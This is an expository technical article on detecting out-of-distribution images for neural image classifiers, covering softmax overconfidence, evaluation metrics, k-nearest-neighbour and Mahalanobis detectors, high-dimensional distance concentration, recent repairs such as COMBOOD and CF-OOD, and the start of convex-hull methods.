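# Out-of-distribution detection for image classifiers using reference sets and geometric methods

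## Detecting images unlike the training data: the basic notions

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns every picture it receives to one class on a fixed list. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying pictures unlike those the classifier learned from, so that someone can set its answer aside. The classifier cannot do this alone, because its list has no entry for "none of these". CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A network trained on it will assign a hospital scan of a liver to one of those ten, and may give that class a probability close to 100%. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) gives this example, with "truck"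 as the answer.

They offer it as an illustration and report no measurement, but others have measured such cases. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) fed X-rays of other body parts and everyday photographs to CheXNet, a common classifier for diseases in chest X-rays. On its own, the network rejected none of them. Newer and much larger systems still fail this way. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts radiology reports. Its developers gave it a synthetic chest X-ray with an apple in it. The model reported a left breast prosthesis, and its confidence stayed high when the testers challenged the reading.

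### Why softmax confidence can be high on anything

A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_K}}$$

"Softmax confidence" is the largest of the class probabilities that the softmax function produces. These probabilities always add up to one, so if a classifier has ten classes and a picture looks nothing like nine of them, the tenth gets a high probability even if it is also a poor match. The exponential in softmax also magnifies differences between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, but multiplying all three logits by five raises the first probability to 99.3%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of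 the problem to the exponential's fast growth. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input eventually makes a ReLU network's prediction highly confident. ReLU networks are a large family built from units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. When an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, past some point $\alpha x$ stays in one region, where logit $k$ equals $\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$. Here $v_k$ holds the weights for class $k$ and $a_k$ is the constant. The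 top logit's lead over every other logit therefore grows linearly with $\alpha$, and softmax pushes the top probability towards 100%. The proof requires only that no two classes share the same weights in that region.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a real image cannot be scaled without limit. To test how much of the effect remains within those limits, they scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, then forced the result back into the valid pixel range. The network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of these images. The failure was milder on real photographs of house numbers, where the same network averaged 80% confidence, compared with 95% on CIFAR-10's own test images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated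 Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proposed adding an extra class to the network that provably outweighs the original ones far from the training data.

The gap between 80% and 95% means that low confidence is some evidence that an image is unfamiliar, but this signal can fail badly. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and ultrasound images without annotations, then tested them on images that contained these objects. Their results contradict the usual assumption that an unfamiliar object makes the output less certain. Anthony and Kamnitsas distinguish detectors that use the output layer from detectors that use what the network computes before it. Detectors based on reference sets or geometric shapes belong to the second kind.

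### From pixels to features

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 rows of 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so a computer represents it as a list of 3,072 numbers. The network transforms this list layer by layer. *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) studies a 20-layer network in which the last layer before the output holds 64 numbers, called the image's feature vector. The output layer then uses a 64-by-10 table of weights and ten constants to turn the feature vector into the ten logits. Other networks have longer feature vectors, often of 512 numbers.

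We can measure how much an image differs from the training images by the distance between its feature vector and theirs. The usual choice is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in two vectors.

The same measurement on raw pixels would mean little. Yousefzadeh (2021) notes in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* that changing the background, the cat's coat colour or its position in the frame moves a picture of a cat a long way in pixel space, though it still shows a cat. The closest pair of images in the CIFAR-10 training set lies 701 units apart, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 255. Adding 20 to every value in a photograph moves it 20 × √3,072, or about 1,109 units. So a slightly brighter copy of a photograph can be farther from the original than another photograph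 is. Yousefzadeh and Mollick found that the test images farthest from the training data in pixel space were extreme in overall brightness, either mostly white or mostly black.

Nearby images share a class more often in feature space than in pixel space, at least on the one network that Yousefzadeh measured. For each CIFAR-10 test image, he found the weighted average of training images that came closest to it and checked the labels of the contributing images. In pixel space, 27% of those images shared the test image's label, compared with 78% in feature space. Chance would give about 10%, since the ten classes are equally common. This is good evidence that nearby feature vectors tend to belong to the same known class, but weaker evidence of where images of an unknown class will fall.

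### In-distribution and out-of-distribution images

In-distribution (ID) images come from the same source as the classifier's training images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from a different source, such as a class the classifier never learned. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that compares detectors under common rules, defines this more precisely using pairs of an image and its correct label. A distribution is OOD if some region contains nearly all of its image-label pairs and almost none of the ID distribution's. Car images are OOD for an animal classifier because no image in the animal data is labeled "car".

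A few datasets recur in this research, and any of them can play either part.

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, 32 pixels square, in the ten classes listed above.
- CIFAR-100 has the same image size and the same counts, spread over 100 classes.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains cropped photographs of the digits on buildings.
- Textures contains close views of surfaces and patterns.
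- ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

Benchmarks call OOD images near-OOD when they closely resemble the training classes and far-OOD when they hardly resemble them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 in the near group, because it also shows distinct objects such as bottles and apples, and put SVHN and Textures in the far group. The labels depend on the ID data. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), the ID images are blood cells, so other microscope images count as near, while photographs of skin and scans of the retina count as far. Few images are obviously unlike all of ImageNet's thousand classes, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD datasets by how difficult they were for detectors. "Near" therefore partly means "difficult" there, and explaining a detector's poor result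 on those datasets by their nearness would be circular.

An image can look different from the training data without belonging to a new class. A blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog, as does one taken with another camera. Zhang and colleagues count such images as ID and call them covariate-shifted, meaning that their appearance has changed but their correct label is still one of the training classes. *FRODO* (2019), a study of chest X-rays, instead counted very noisy chest images as OOD, along with X-rays of heads and legs. Either choice can be sensible, since a clinic may well want an alarm for an X-ray too noisy to read. But a distance is a single number, so we cannot tell from it alone whether the content or the camera made it large.

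Most experiments test detection by mixing two datasets. In *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich (2021) warns that this is usually easier than spotting a new class within one collection, because two datasets differ in overall image statistics as well as in content. His example is a project that photographed stream insects to judge water quality. The classifier covered 54 classes with about 90% accuracy, but the United States alone has some 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and samples also contain leaves and pebbles. In 2011, with the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the system wrongly rejected about 20% of known insects and wrongly accepted about 20% of new ones. Dietterich judged the system unusable until someone solved that problem.

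### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each image a score. Here a higher score means less like the reference set, which is the collection of stored ID feature vectors that serves for comparison. The alarm sounds when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose that a detector gives ten ID and ten OOD images these invented scores:

| Images | Scores, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
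| ID | 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.4, 2.9, 3.3, 4.6 |
| OOD | 2.0, 3.0, 3.8, 4.1, 4.9, 5.5, 6.2, 7.0, 8.4, 9.7 |

With a threshold of 3.5, the detector flags one of the ten ID images (4.6), so the false alarm rate is 10%. It flags eight of the ten OOD images, so the detection rate is 80%. Raising the threshold to 5.0 removes the false alarm but cuts the detection rate to 50%.

AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image scores higher than a randomly chosen ID image. The table gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs to compare. The OOD image at 2.0 scores higher than five ID images, the one at 3.0 higher than eight, those at 3.8 and 4.1 higher than nine each, and the other six higher than all ten. The OOD image therefore has the higher score in 5 + 8 + 9 + 9 + 60 = 91 pairs, so the AUROC is 91%. Random guessing gives 50%. AUROC stands for "area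 under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the probability defined above.

FPR95 is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. With ten ID images, the threshold cannot accept exactly 95%, so it has to accept all ten, which puts it at 4.6. Four OOD images (2.0, 3.0, 3.8 and 4.1) are then accepted too, and FPR95 is 40%. Without the ID image at 4.6, the threshold would fall to 3.3 and FPR95 to 20%. A single image matters less in real tests, which use thousands, but FPR95 always depends on the few ID images with the highest scores, and AUROC can be good even when those scores are high.

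Readers who compare false positive rates (FPRs) across papers need to check which class counts as "positive". In the definition above, ID images are the positives, so a false positive is an OOD image that escapes detection. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images. On the toy scores, catching all ten OOD images requires a threshold just below 2.0, which produces five false alarms. The same detector thus has an "FPR95" of 40% or 50%, depending on the paper. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) instead reports the share of OOD images caught while 95% of ID images pass, and raises it from 14.0% to 39.1% for a CIFAR-10 network tested on pictures of scenes. Under the definition above, that is a drop in FPR95 from 86.0% to 60.9%. Hendrycks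 and Gimpel show that AUROC stays the same when the classes are swapped and the sign of the scores is reversed.

These measures allow a fairer assessment of softmax confidence. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) gathered results from earlier studies, in which its AUROC ranged from about 75% to 99%, well above guessing. For the CIFAR-10 network that averaged 80% confidence on house numbers, Hein and colleagues report an AUROC of 85%. On the chest X-rays in *FRODO*, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 80% and a distance between features had one of 99%, but the unfamiliar images included heads and legs, which are easy to tell from chests.

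Finding OOD images is also a separate task from finding the classifier's own mistakes. A cat image that the network classifies as a dog is still an ID image. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested the detection of such mistakes among ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 92%, compared with 82% for a simple feature distance.

### Separate images for separate jobs

Building and testing a detector takes several sets of images, each with its own job.

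| Set | Images | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | ID | Fits the classifier's weights |
| Reference set | ID | Supplies the stored feature vectors |
| Calibration set | ID | Fixes the alarm threshold |
| Tuning outliers | OOD | Guide the choice of the detector's settings |
| Held-out OOD set | OOD, from sources that played no part in the design | Measures the detection rate at the end |

Many detectors reuse the training images as the reference set, but the calibration images must be in neither the training set nor the reference set. An image that is also in the reference set lies at distance zero from its own stored copy, so a threshold based on such images would be far too low, and nearly every new image would be flagged as OOD. Gogulapati uses separate ID images for each purpose. Of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 45,000 train the network, 1,000 form the reference set, 1,000 set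 the threshold, and the other 3,000 are used for smaller choices. The official 10,000 test images are used only at the end.

Calibration images are useful only for setting the false alarm rate. They include no OOD images, so they can't show how many the detector will catch. Tuning outliers can help with that, but may fit the detector to one kind of outlier. *Uncertainty-Estimation with Normalized Logits for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) used random noise for tuning and real photographs for testing. Zhang and colleagues tune their CIFAR-10 detectors on 1,000 pictures from 20 categories of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and test on its other categories, after removing 1,203 pictures that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. The test categories are new, but they come from the same collection as the tuning pictures, so this part of the test is not strictly held out.

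### Two geometric questions

Once the reference images are represented as points, a detector can measure how far a new image lies from the stored examples, or check whether it falls outside a shape drawn around them. These two methods can disagree. Suppose each feature vector has only two numbers, and the stored examples are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). A new image at (1.5, 1.5) lies inside the triangle they form, but its nearest stored example is 2.1 units away. Another at (4.5, 0) lies outside the triangle but only 0.5 units from a stored example. A detector based on the nearest distance would rate the first image as more unusual, while one based on the triangle would flag only the second.

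## Distance to the nearest reference images

A k-nearest-neighbour detector, or k-NN detector, scores a new image by its distance to the k-th closest stored example, where k is a whole number that the designer fixes in advance. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, gave the method the form that later work builds on:

1. Run every reference image through the classifier and store its feature vector, $\phi(x)$.
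2. Scale each vector to unit length by dividing it by its own length: $z=\phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$.
3. Do the same with the new image, and measure the Euclidean distance from its scaled vector to every stored one.
4. Sort these distances. The k-th smallest is the score.
5. Sound the alarm if the score exceeds the threshold, which lets 95% of ID images pass.

When k is greater than 1, a single outlier in the reference set cannot make an out-of-distribution image appear in-distribution. The best value of k depends on the size of the reference set.

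Suppose each feature vector has only two numbers and the reference set holds six images. Two new images, P and Q, have feature vectors (21, 20) and (5, 0). Their lengths are 29 and 5, so scaling them to unit length gives (0.72, 0.69) and (1, 0).

| Reference image | Feature vector | Length | Scaled vector | Distance to P | Distance to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 5 | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.12 | 0.63 |
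| B | (12, 5) | 13 | (0.92, 0.38) | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| C | (15, 8) | 17 | (0.88, 0.47) | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| D | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| E | (5, 12) | 13 | (0.38, 0.92) | 0.41 | 1.11 |
| F | (8, 15) | 17 | (0.47, 0.88) | 0.32 | 1.03 |

With k = 2, P scores 0.17 (its distance to D) and Q scores 0.49 (its distance to C). If the threshold set from the calibration images is 0.30, the detector flags only Q as out-of-distribution.

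Without the scaling step, the order reverses. P's second-nearest reference image is F, 13.9 units away, while Q's is D, 4.5 units away. P is a long vector, and the long reference vectors lie far apart. Q is short and lies near the short vectors A and D, although no reference image shares its direction. After scaling to unit length, the squared distance between two vectors at an angle $\theta$ is $2-2\cos\theta$, so the score depends only on direction and can't exceed 2.

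### From neighbours' labels to neighbours' distances

An earlier method, *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018), uses the labels of the nearest training images but ignores their distances. It finds the 75 closest training images at every layer of a network and, for each candidate class, counts the neighbours across all layers that carry a different label. It then computes the share of calibration images with at least as many disagreeing neighbours. The class with the highest share becomes the prediction, and that share is its "credibility". For example, a network with four layers gives 300 neighbours. If 20 of them disagree with the predicted class, and 45 of 750 calibration images had 20 or more disagreements, the credibility is 45/750, or 6%.

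Papernot and McDaniel tested a handwritten-digit classifier on pictures of printed letters. Credibility averaged 6%, and softmax confidence averaged 33%. For a house-number classifier tested on CIFAR-10, the averages were 15% and 52%. But credibility also varied widely on the house-number test images, so we can't tell from these averages how many OOD images a threshold would catch. The neighbours also helped find labelling problems, because when the method gave high credibility to a class other than the official label, the label was often wrong or the image ambiguous. In *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst compare this kind of credibility check to admission control in computer security, which decides whether to accept an input.

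Counting the labels of an image's nearest neighbours ignores how far away those neighbours are. If an image lies far from all the training data but its 75 nearest neighbours at each layer happen to be trucks, the labels still agree perfectly. The k-NN detector of Sun and colleagues instead ignores the labels and uses the distance to the training data, measured only at the last layer before the output.

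The distance to the k-th neighbour also indicates how dense ID images are around the new image. If it is large, a large region around the image contains only k reference points, so ID images are rare there. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on this distance gives the same decisions as the best possible rule based on estimated densities, assuming that OOD images fall evenly over the region where ID images are rare. An unfamiliar class whose features land among those of a known class breaks that assumption, and even a perfect density estimate would miss it.

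### Class means in place of stored points

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the stored points with a summary of them. They computed the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together. The matrix records how much each feature varies around its class mean and how the features vary together. Their score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean:

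$$M(x)=\min_c\;(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to differences in directions where ID images vary a lot. If two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25, an image 2 units from the mean along the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1, while an image 2 units away along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16.

The formula assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional bell curve, and that every class has the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that, if the assumption holds, the correct class probabilities have exactly the softmax form, so the features of a softmax classifier "might also follow" such a distribution. However, features with other distributions can produce the same softmax probabilities. Lee and colleagues also found that picking the class with the smallest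 Mahalanobis distance was as accurate as softmax. This is weak support because the term $\phi(x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x)$ in the expanded formula is the same for every class and cancels when the classes are compared. The detector depends on this term, but accuracy cannot show whether it measures well how unusual an image is.

In tests of a CIFAR-10 network on SVHN, FPR95 fell from 67.5% with softmax confidence to 45.5% with the plain Mahalanobis score. Combining the scores of several layers and slightly altering each test image to better separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution images lowered it to 3.6%.

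Sun and colleagues ran a standard statistical test on their network's features, and it rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class. They then compared the detectors on a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features, using k = 50 and all 50,000 training images as the reference set. LSUN, iSUN and Places365 are collections of scenes.

| OOD images | FPR95, softmax confidence | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, k-NN |
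|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 59.7% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| LSUN | 45.2% | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| iSUN | 54.6% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 66.5% | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Places365 | 62.5% | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 57.7% | 37.9% | 29.2% |

The Mahalanobis score was better on three of the five collections, but the k-NN detector has the better average because the Mahalanobis score failed badly on the other two. A designer who doesn't know what kind of strange image will arrive may well prefer k-NN because its performance is steadier.

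On ImageNet the difference was larger. With an ordinary network, k-NN let through 54.7% of OOD images, compared with 87.4% for the Mahalanobis score. Sun and colleagues also tested a network trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. With that network, the figures were 38.5% for k-NN and 63.2% for a Mahalanobis detector. They attribute the gap to ImageNet's thousand classes, which make one shared bell shape less plausible.

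### What scaling to unit length changed

The scaling step accounts for most of the k-NN detector's success on ImageNet. In the network with contrastive training, it lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points; the unscaled version had accepted nearly every OOD image as ID. Sun and colleagues found that ID images had longer feature vectors than OOD images. Long vectors can lie far apart even when they point in similar directions, so unscaled distances between ID images were large. Unscaled distances fail in the same way in the toy example, where P is the ID image and Q is the OOD one.

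Scaling also helps the Mahalanobis score. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) noted that the score missed 58.2% of OOD images with an ImageNet network of 87.1% accuracy, but only 31.3% with a less accurate one (84.5%). They traced much of the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If a class's feature vectors followed a Gaussian distribution in about a thousand dimensions, nearly all would have almost the same length, because the random variations across so many dimensions average out. In the network with poor detection, lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes.

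The Mahalanobis score in that network increased with the length of the feature vector, for both ID and OOD images. Many OOD images had short vectors, so the score classed them as ID. Müller and Hein say this is why the score often misses images as simple as a plain black square, which activate the network only weakly. Detection improved when they artificially lengthened the feature vectors of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them.

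They address this by scaling every vector to unit length before computing the means and the covariance. They measured how far the spread of individual classes departed from the shared covariance. Scaling cut this from 0.26 to 0.12 in the network with the long and short vectors, and left it at 0.05 in the network that already worked well. Across 44 ImageNet networks, scaling consistently lowered FPR95. Their best result was 18.4%, on a collection of OOD images called NINCO. So part of the Mahalanobis score's poor performance on ImageNet came from a fault that scaling reduces, although scaling only brings the features closer to the Gaussian assumption.

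### Why distances become less informative in many dimensions

Feature vectors often have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and distances behave oddly in spaces of that size. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, recall a result from 1999. Under broad conditions, as the number of features grows, the farthest and the nearest of a set of random points become almost equally distant:

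$$\frac{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}{D_{\min}}\to 0$$

Statisticians call this the concentration of distances. Ghosal and colleagues illustrate it with 50,000 points scattered evenly in a cube with sides of length 1. In 2,048 dimensions, a smaller cube needs sides of 0.9958 to hold ten of the points on average, because 0.9958 multiplied by itself 2,048 times is about 10/50,000. In two dimensions, sides of 0.014 would be enough. The ten "nearest" points in 2,048 dimensions are therefore spread over almost the whole range of every feature.

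This happens because a squared distance is a sum with one term per feature, and in a long sum of independent terms the large and small ones largely offset each other. *CFOF* (Angiulli, 2019) gives the general rule that the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of features, while the spread of distances approaches a constant. For two random points in the unit cube, the average distance in two dimensions is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.25, almost half the average. In 2,048 dimensions, the average is 18.5, but the standard deviation is still about 0.24, only 1.3% of the average.

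Small relative differences between scores do not by themselves make a detector worse. Adding 100 to every score would shrink the relative differences but leave AUROC unchanged. Detection suffers when features carry no information about whether an image is OOD. Suppose an OOD image differs from the ID images by a full unit in only one feature, which adds 1 to its average squared distance from them. With two features, squared distances between ID points vary by about 0.28, so an increase of 1 is easy to detect. With 2,048 features, they vary by about 8.9, and the same increase is too small to detect reliably.

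Ghosal and colleagues prove a related bound. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in density between ID and OOD regions, $N$ the number of stored points and $m$ the number of features. The difference that a k-NN detector estimates is at least

$$\Delta-O\!\left((k/N)^{1/m}+k^{-1/2}\right)$$

where $O$ hides an unknown constant factor. With k = 50 and 50,000 stored points, the first error term is 0.03 for two features, 0.50 for ten and 0.99 for 512. But this is a lower bound, so a large error term removes the guarantee of good detection without proving that detection will be bad.

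Real features are also far from independent. Angiulli notes that concentration depends on the number of independent ways the data can vary, which may be much smaller than the length of the vector. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) found that k-NN distances in networks that label every pixel of an image did not collapse onto a single value. Shortening the feature vectors greatly helped one type of network (ConvNeXt), while another (ViT) worked best with vectors of the original length, although both started from the same length. The number of features alone is therefore a poor guide to how much concentration hurts a given network.

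### Repairs to the features, the stored points and the score

To reduce the effect of uninformative features, Ghosal and colleagues train the network to compute each class's logit from only the features that contribute most to it. Detection then uses ordinary k-NN distance. On a CIFAR-100 network, average FPR95 fell from 47.2% to 31.3%, with no loss of classification accuracy. Keeping too few features would also discard information that separates ID from OOD images, and an intermediate number worked best in their experiments. The method requires retraining the network, so it is not an option for anyone who has only a finished classifier.

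#### COMBOOD

Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, leave the classifier as it is and add the two kinds of distance together. With the sign turned so that higher means stranger, and leaving out a constant that is the same for every image, their score is

$$S(x)=\sqrt{m}\,\log d_k(x)+\tfrac12\,d_M(x)^2$$

where $d_k$ is the k-NN distance on scaled features and $d_M$ is a Mahalanobis distance to a single overall mean. The two parts use different features. For $d_M$, the method records only the largest and smallest value that enters each activation layer (a layer that applies a function such as ReLU), so a network with 20 such layers yields 40 numbers. These short vectors avoid much of the dimension problem, and they restore some of the information about magnitude that scaling removes.

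In the cube example, concentration shrinks the relative spread of distances in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Multiplying the logarithm by $\sqrt{m}$ offsets this shrinkage and keeps the k-NN part from becoming negligible in the sum. The factor does not change how that part ranks images, so it cannot recover information that the distances have lost.

Rajasekaran and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| ID images | OOD images | k-NN | COMBOOD |
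|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet | near | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet | far | 98.0% | 98.4% |

Most of the gains are small, and near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100 got worse. The Mahalanobis part alone reached only 70.8% there, and the method adds both parts without weights that could reduce the influence of the weaker one. Rajasekaran and colleagues name this fixed combination as a limitation. The far-OOD average for CIFAR-100 includes both a rise in AUROC from 84.2% to 97.7% on SVHN and a fall from 82.4% to 77.7% on handwritten digits.

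#### Feature Bank Enhancement

*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) alters the stored vectors instead. Some training images have extreme values in certain features, which puts them far from most ID images and sometimes closer to OOD ones. For each feature, the method computes the average over the training images and the distance from that average within which a chosen percentage of them lie. It then moves any stored value beyond that distance back to the boundary. If a feature averages 0.5 and the permitted distance is 0.3, a stored value of 1.4 becomes 0.8. The method does not change the new image's features.

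This leaves the number of dimensions unchanged but limits how much an extreme stored value can add to a distance. On an ImageNet network with iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, as near-OOD images, the change lowered k-NN's FPR95 by 5.65 percentage points. Liu and colleagues' main results use a different detector, NNGuide, which combines the neighbour distance with information from the classifier's output. The change lowered NNGuide's average FPR95 over five OOD collections from 27.9% to 25.3%. Plain k-NN averaged 38.9%, but on Textures its FPR95 was 15.6%, compared with 20.4% for the improved NNGuide. The boundary needs tuning, because a tight one removes useful differences along with the extremes.

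Liu and colleagues support the idea with a simulation in which clipping raises the chance that an OOD point lies farther from a stored point than an ID point does. The simulation assumes that OOD features vary more than ID features, which would not hold for an unfamiliar class that forms a tight cluster near a known one.

#### CF-OOD

Angiulli, Fassetti and Zupi (2026), in *CF-OOD*, replace distances with ranks. Their method builds on the Concentration Free Outlier Factor (CFOF) that Angiulli had introduced in 2017. A k-NN detector measures how far the new image must look to find k reference points. CFOF turns this around and finds how long the reference points' own lists of nearest neighbours must be before a given share of them include the new image. For a new image $x$ and a reference set of $n$ points,

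$$\text{CFOF}(x)=\min\left\{\frac{k}{n}\,:\,N_k(x)\ge \varrho n\right\}$$

where $N_k(x)$ is the number of reference points that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours, and $\varrho$ is the required share.

Each of the six reference images above counts itself as its own first neighbour. P comes second on A's list, third on D's, and fourth on the other four. If the required share is one third, two of the six lists must include P. Lists of length three are enough, so P scores 3/6 = 0.50. Q comes fourth on B's list, fifth on C's, and last on all the others, so it needs lists of length five and scores 5/6 = 0.83.

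Doubling every distance would leave these scores unchanged, and so would squeezing all the distances together, as long as their order stayed the same. Angiulli proves that CFOF does not concentrate, while k-NN distance scores do. For data with very many independent features,

$$\text{CFOF}(x)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{z\sqrt{\kappa-1}+2\,\Phi^{-1}(\varrho)}{\sqrt{\kappa+3}}\right)$$

Here $z$ is the point's squared distance from the centre of the data, in standard deviations above the average. The kurtosis $\kappa$ measures how often extreme values occur and equals 3 for Gaussian data. $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard deviations into a share between 0 and 1. With Gaussian data and a required share of 5%, a typical point ($z=0$) scores about 0.09 and a far one ($z=3$) about 0.65. The number of features does not appear in the formula, so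 adding more features does not close the gap between these scores.

A simpler method would fix the length of these lists and count how many include the new image. This fails in high dimensions because a few points, called hubs, appear on very many lists while most appear on hardly any, so ordinary images also look like outliers. Varying the lists' length avoids this problem.

The theorem concerns unusual points from the same distribution as the rest, whereas OOD images come from a different one. Also, if uninformative features have scrambled the order of the distances, the ranks are scrambled too. The evidence that CF-OOD can detect OOD images therefore comes from experiments. Angiulli and colleagues apply CFOF to scaled feature vectors and report a higher AUROC than k-NN in 80% of their comparisons and a lower one in 15%. Two of the eight OOD collections were pure random noise. These percentages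 don't show how large the differences were, so it is hard to compare this gain with those of the other repairs.

### Memory and search time

A k-NN detector has to store the features of its reference images for as long as it runs. At four bytes per number, the features take up about 100 megabytes for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 512 features each, and about 10 gigabytes for ImageNet's 1.2 million training images with 2,048 features each. The Mahalanobis score for the same ImageNet features needs only 1,000 class means and one 2,048-by-2,048 matrix, which take up about 25 megabytes.

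An exact search compares the new image with every stored vector, which for ImageNet means about 2.5 billion multiplications. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, searching the full reference set added only 3.3 milliseconds to the 7.0 needed to classify an ImageNet picture and read off its softmax confidence, for a total of 10.3. The Mahalanobis score took 35.8 milliseconds, although it needs little memory. A program that applies the Mahalanobis formula separately to each of the 1,000 classes performs about 4.2 billion multiplications, more than the neighbour search.

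Storing fewer images reduces both memory use and search time. With a random 1% of the ImageNet training set and k reduced to match, Sun and colleagues measured no extra time, and FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2% on the network with contrastive training. Angiulli and colleagues likewise report that a small fraction of the ID data is enough for CF-OOD, which uses the distances from each reference point to the others, computed in advance and stored as a histogram.

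Papernot and McDaniel needed more computation because they searched every layer, and the first layers of their networks produce tens of thousands of numbers per image. They used locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into groups so that similar ones tend to land together, and searched only the matching groups. Approximate searches like this can miss a true nearest neighbour and return one farther away, so calibration images should go through the same search as new ones.

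The repairs add little time once the reference set is in place. In Liu and colleagues' tests, clipping the stored features increased the total processing time for five OOD collections from 258 to 263 seconds. COMBOOD took 5.4 milliseconds per image on an ImageNet network, but Rajasekaran and colleagues ran its two halves in parallel and counted only the time of the slower one.

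## The convex hull of the training data

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A detector can flag every new image whose vector falls outside the hull, or it can flag only those whose distance from the hull exceeds a threshold. The first option fails for images because almost every ordinary image falls outside the hull.

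For reference vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the hull is the set of all their weighted averages:

$$H=\left\{\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i x_i \;:\; \alpha_i\ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i=1\right\}$$

The point (1.5, 1.5) is in the convex hull of the three references (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) because it is their weighted average, with weights of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375.

### Computing membership and distance

One way to test whether a new point is inside the hull is to list the hull's flat faces and check which side of each the point lies on. This works in two or three dimensions but quickly becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. *Tighten The Lasso* (Itai, Bar Ilan and Lazebnik, 2025) gives the running time of a fast algorithm for computing the whole hull of $n$ points with $d$ features as growing with $n\log n+n^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$. For 50,000 images with 64 features, the second term is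 50,000 to the power of 32, or about $10^{150}$.

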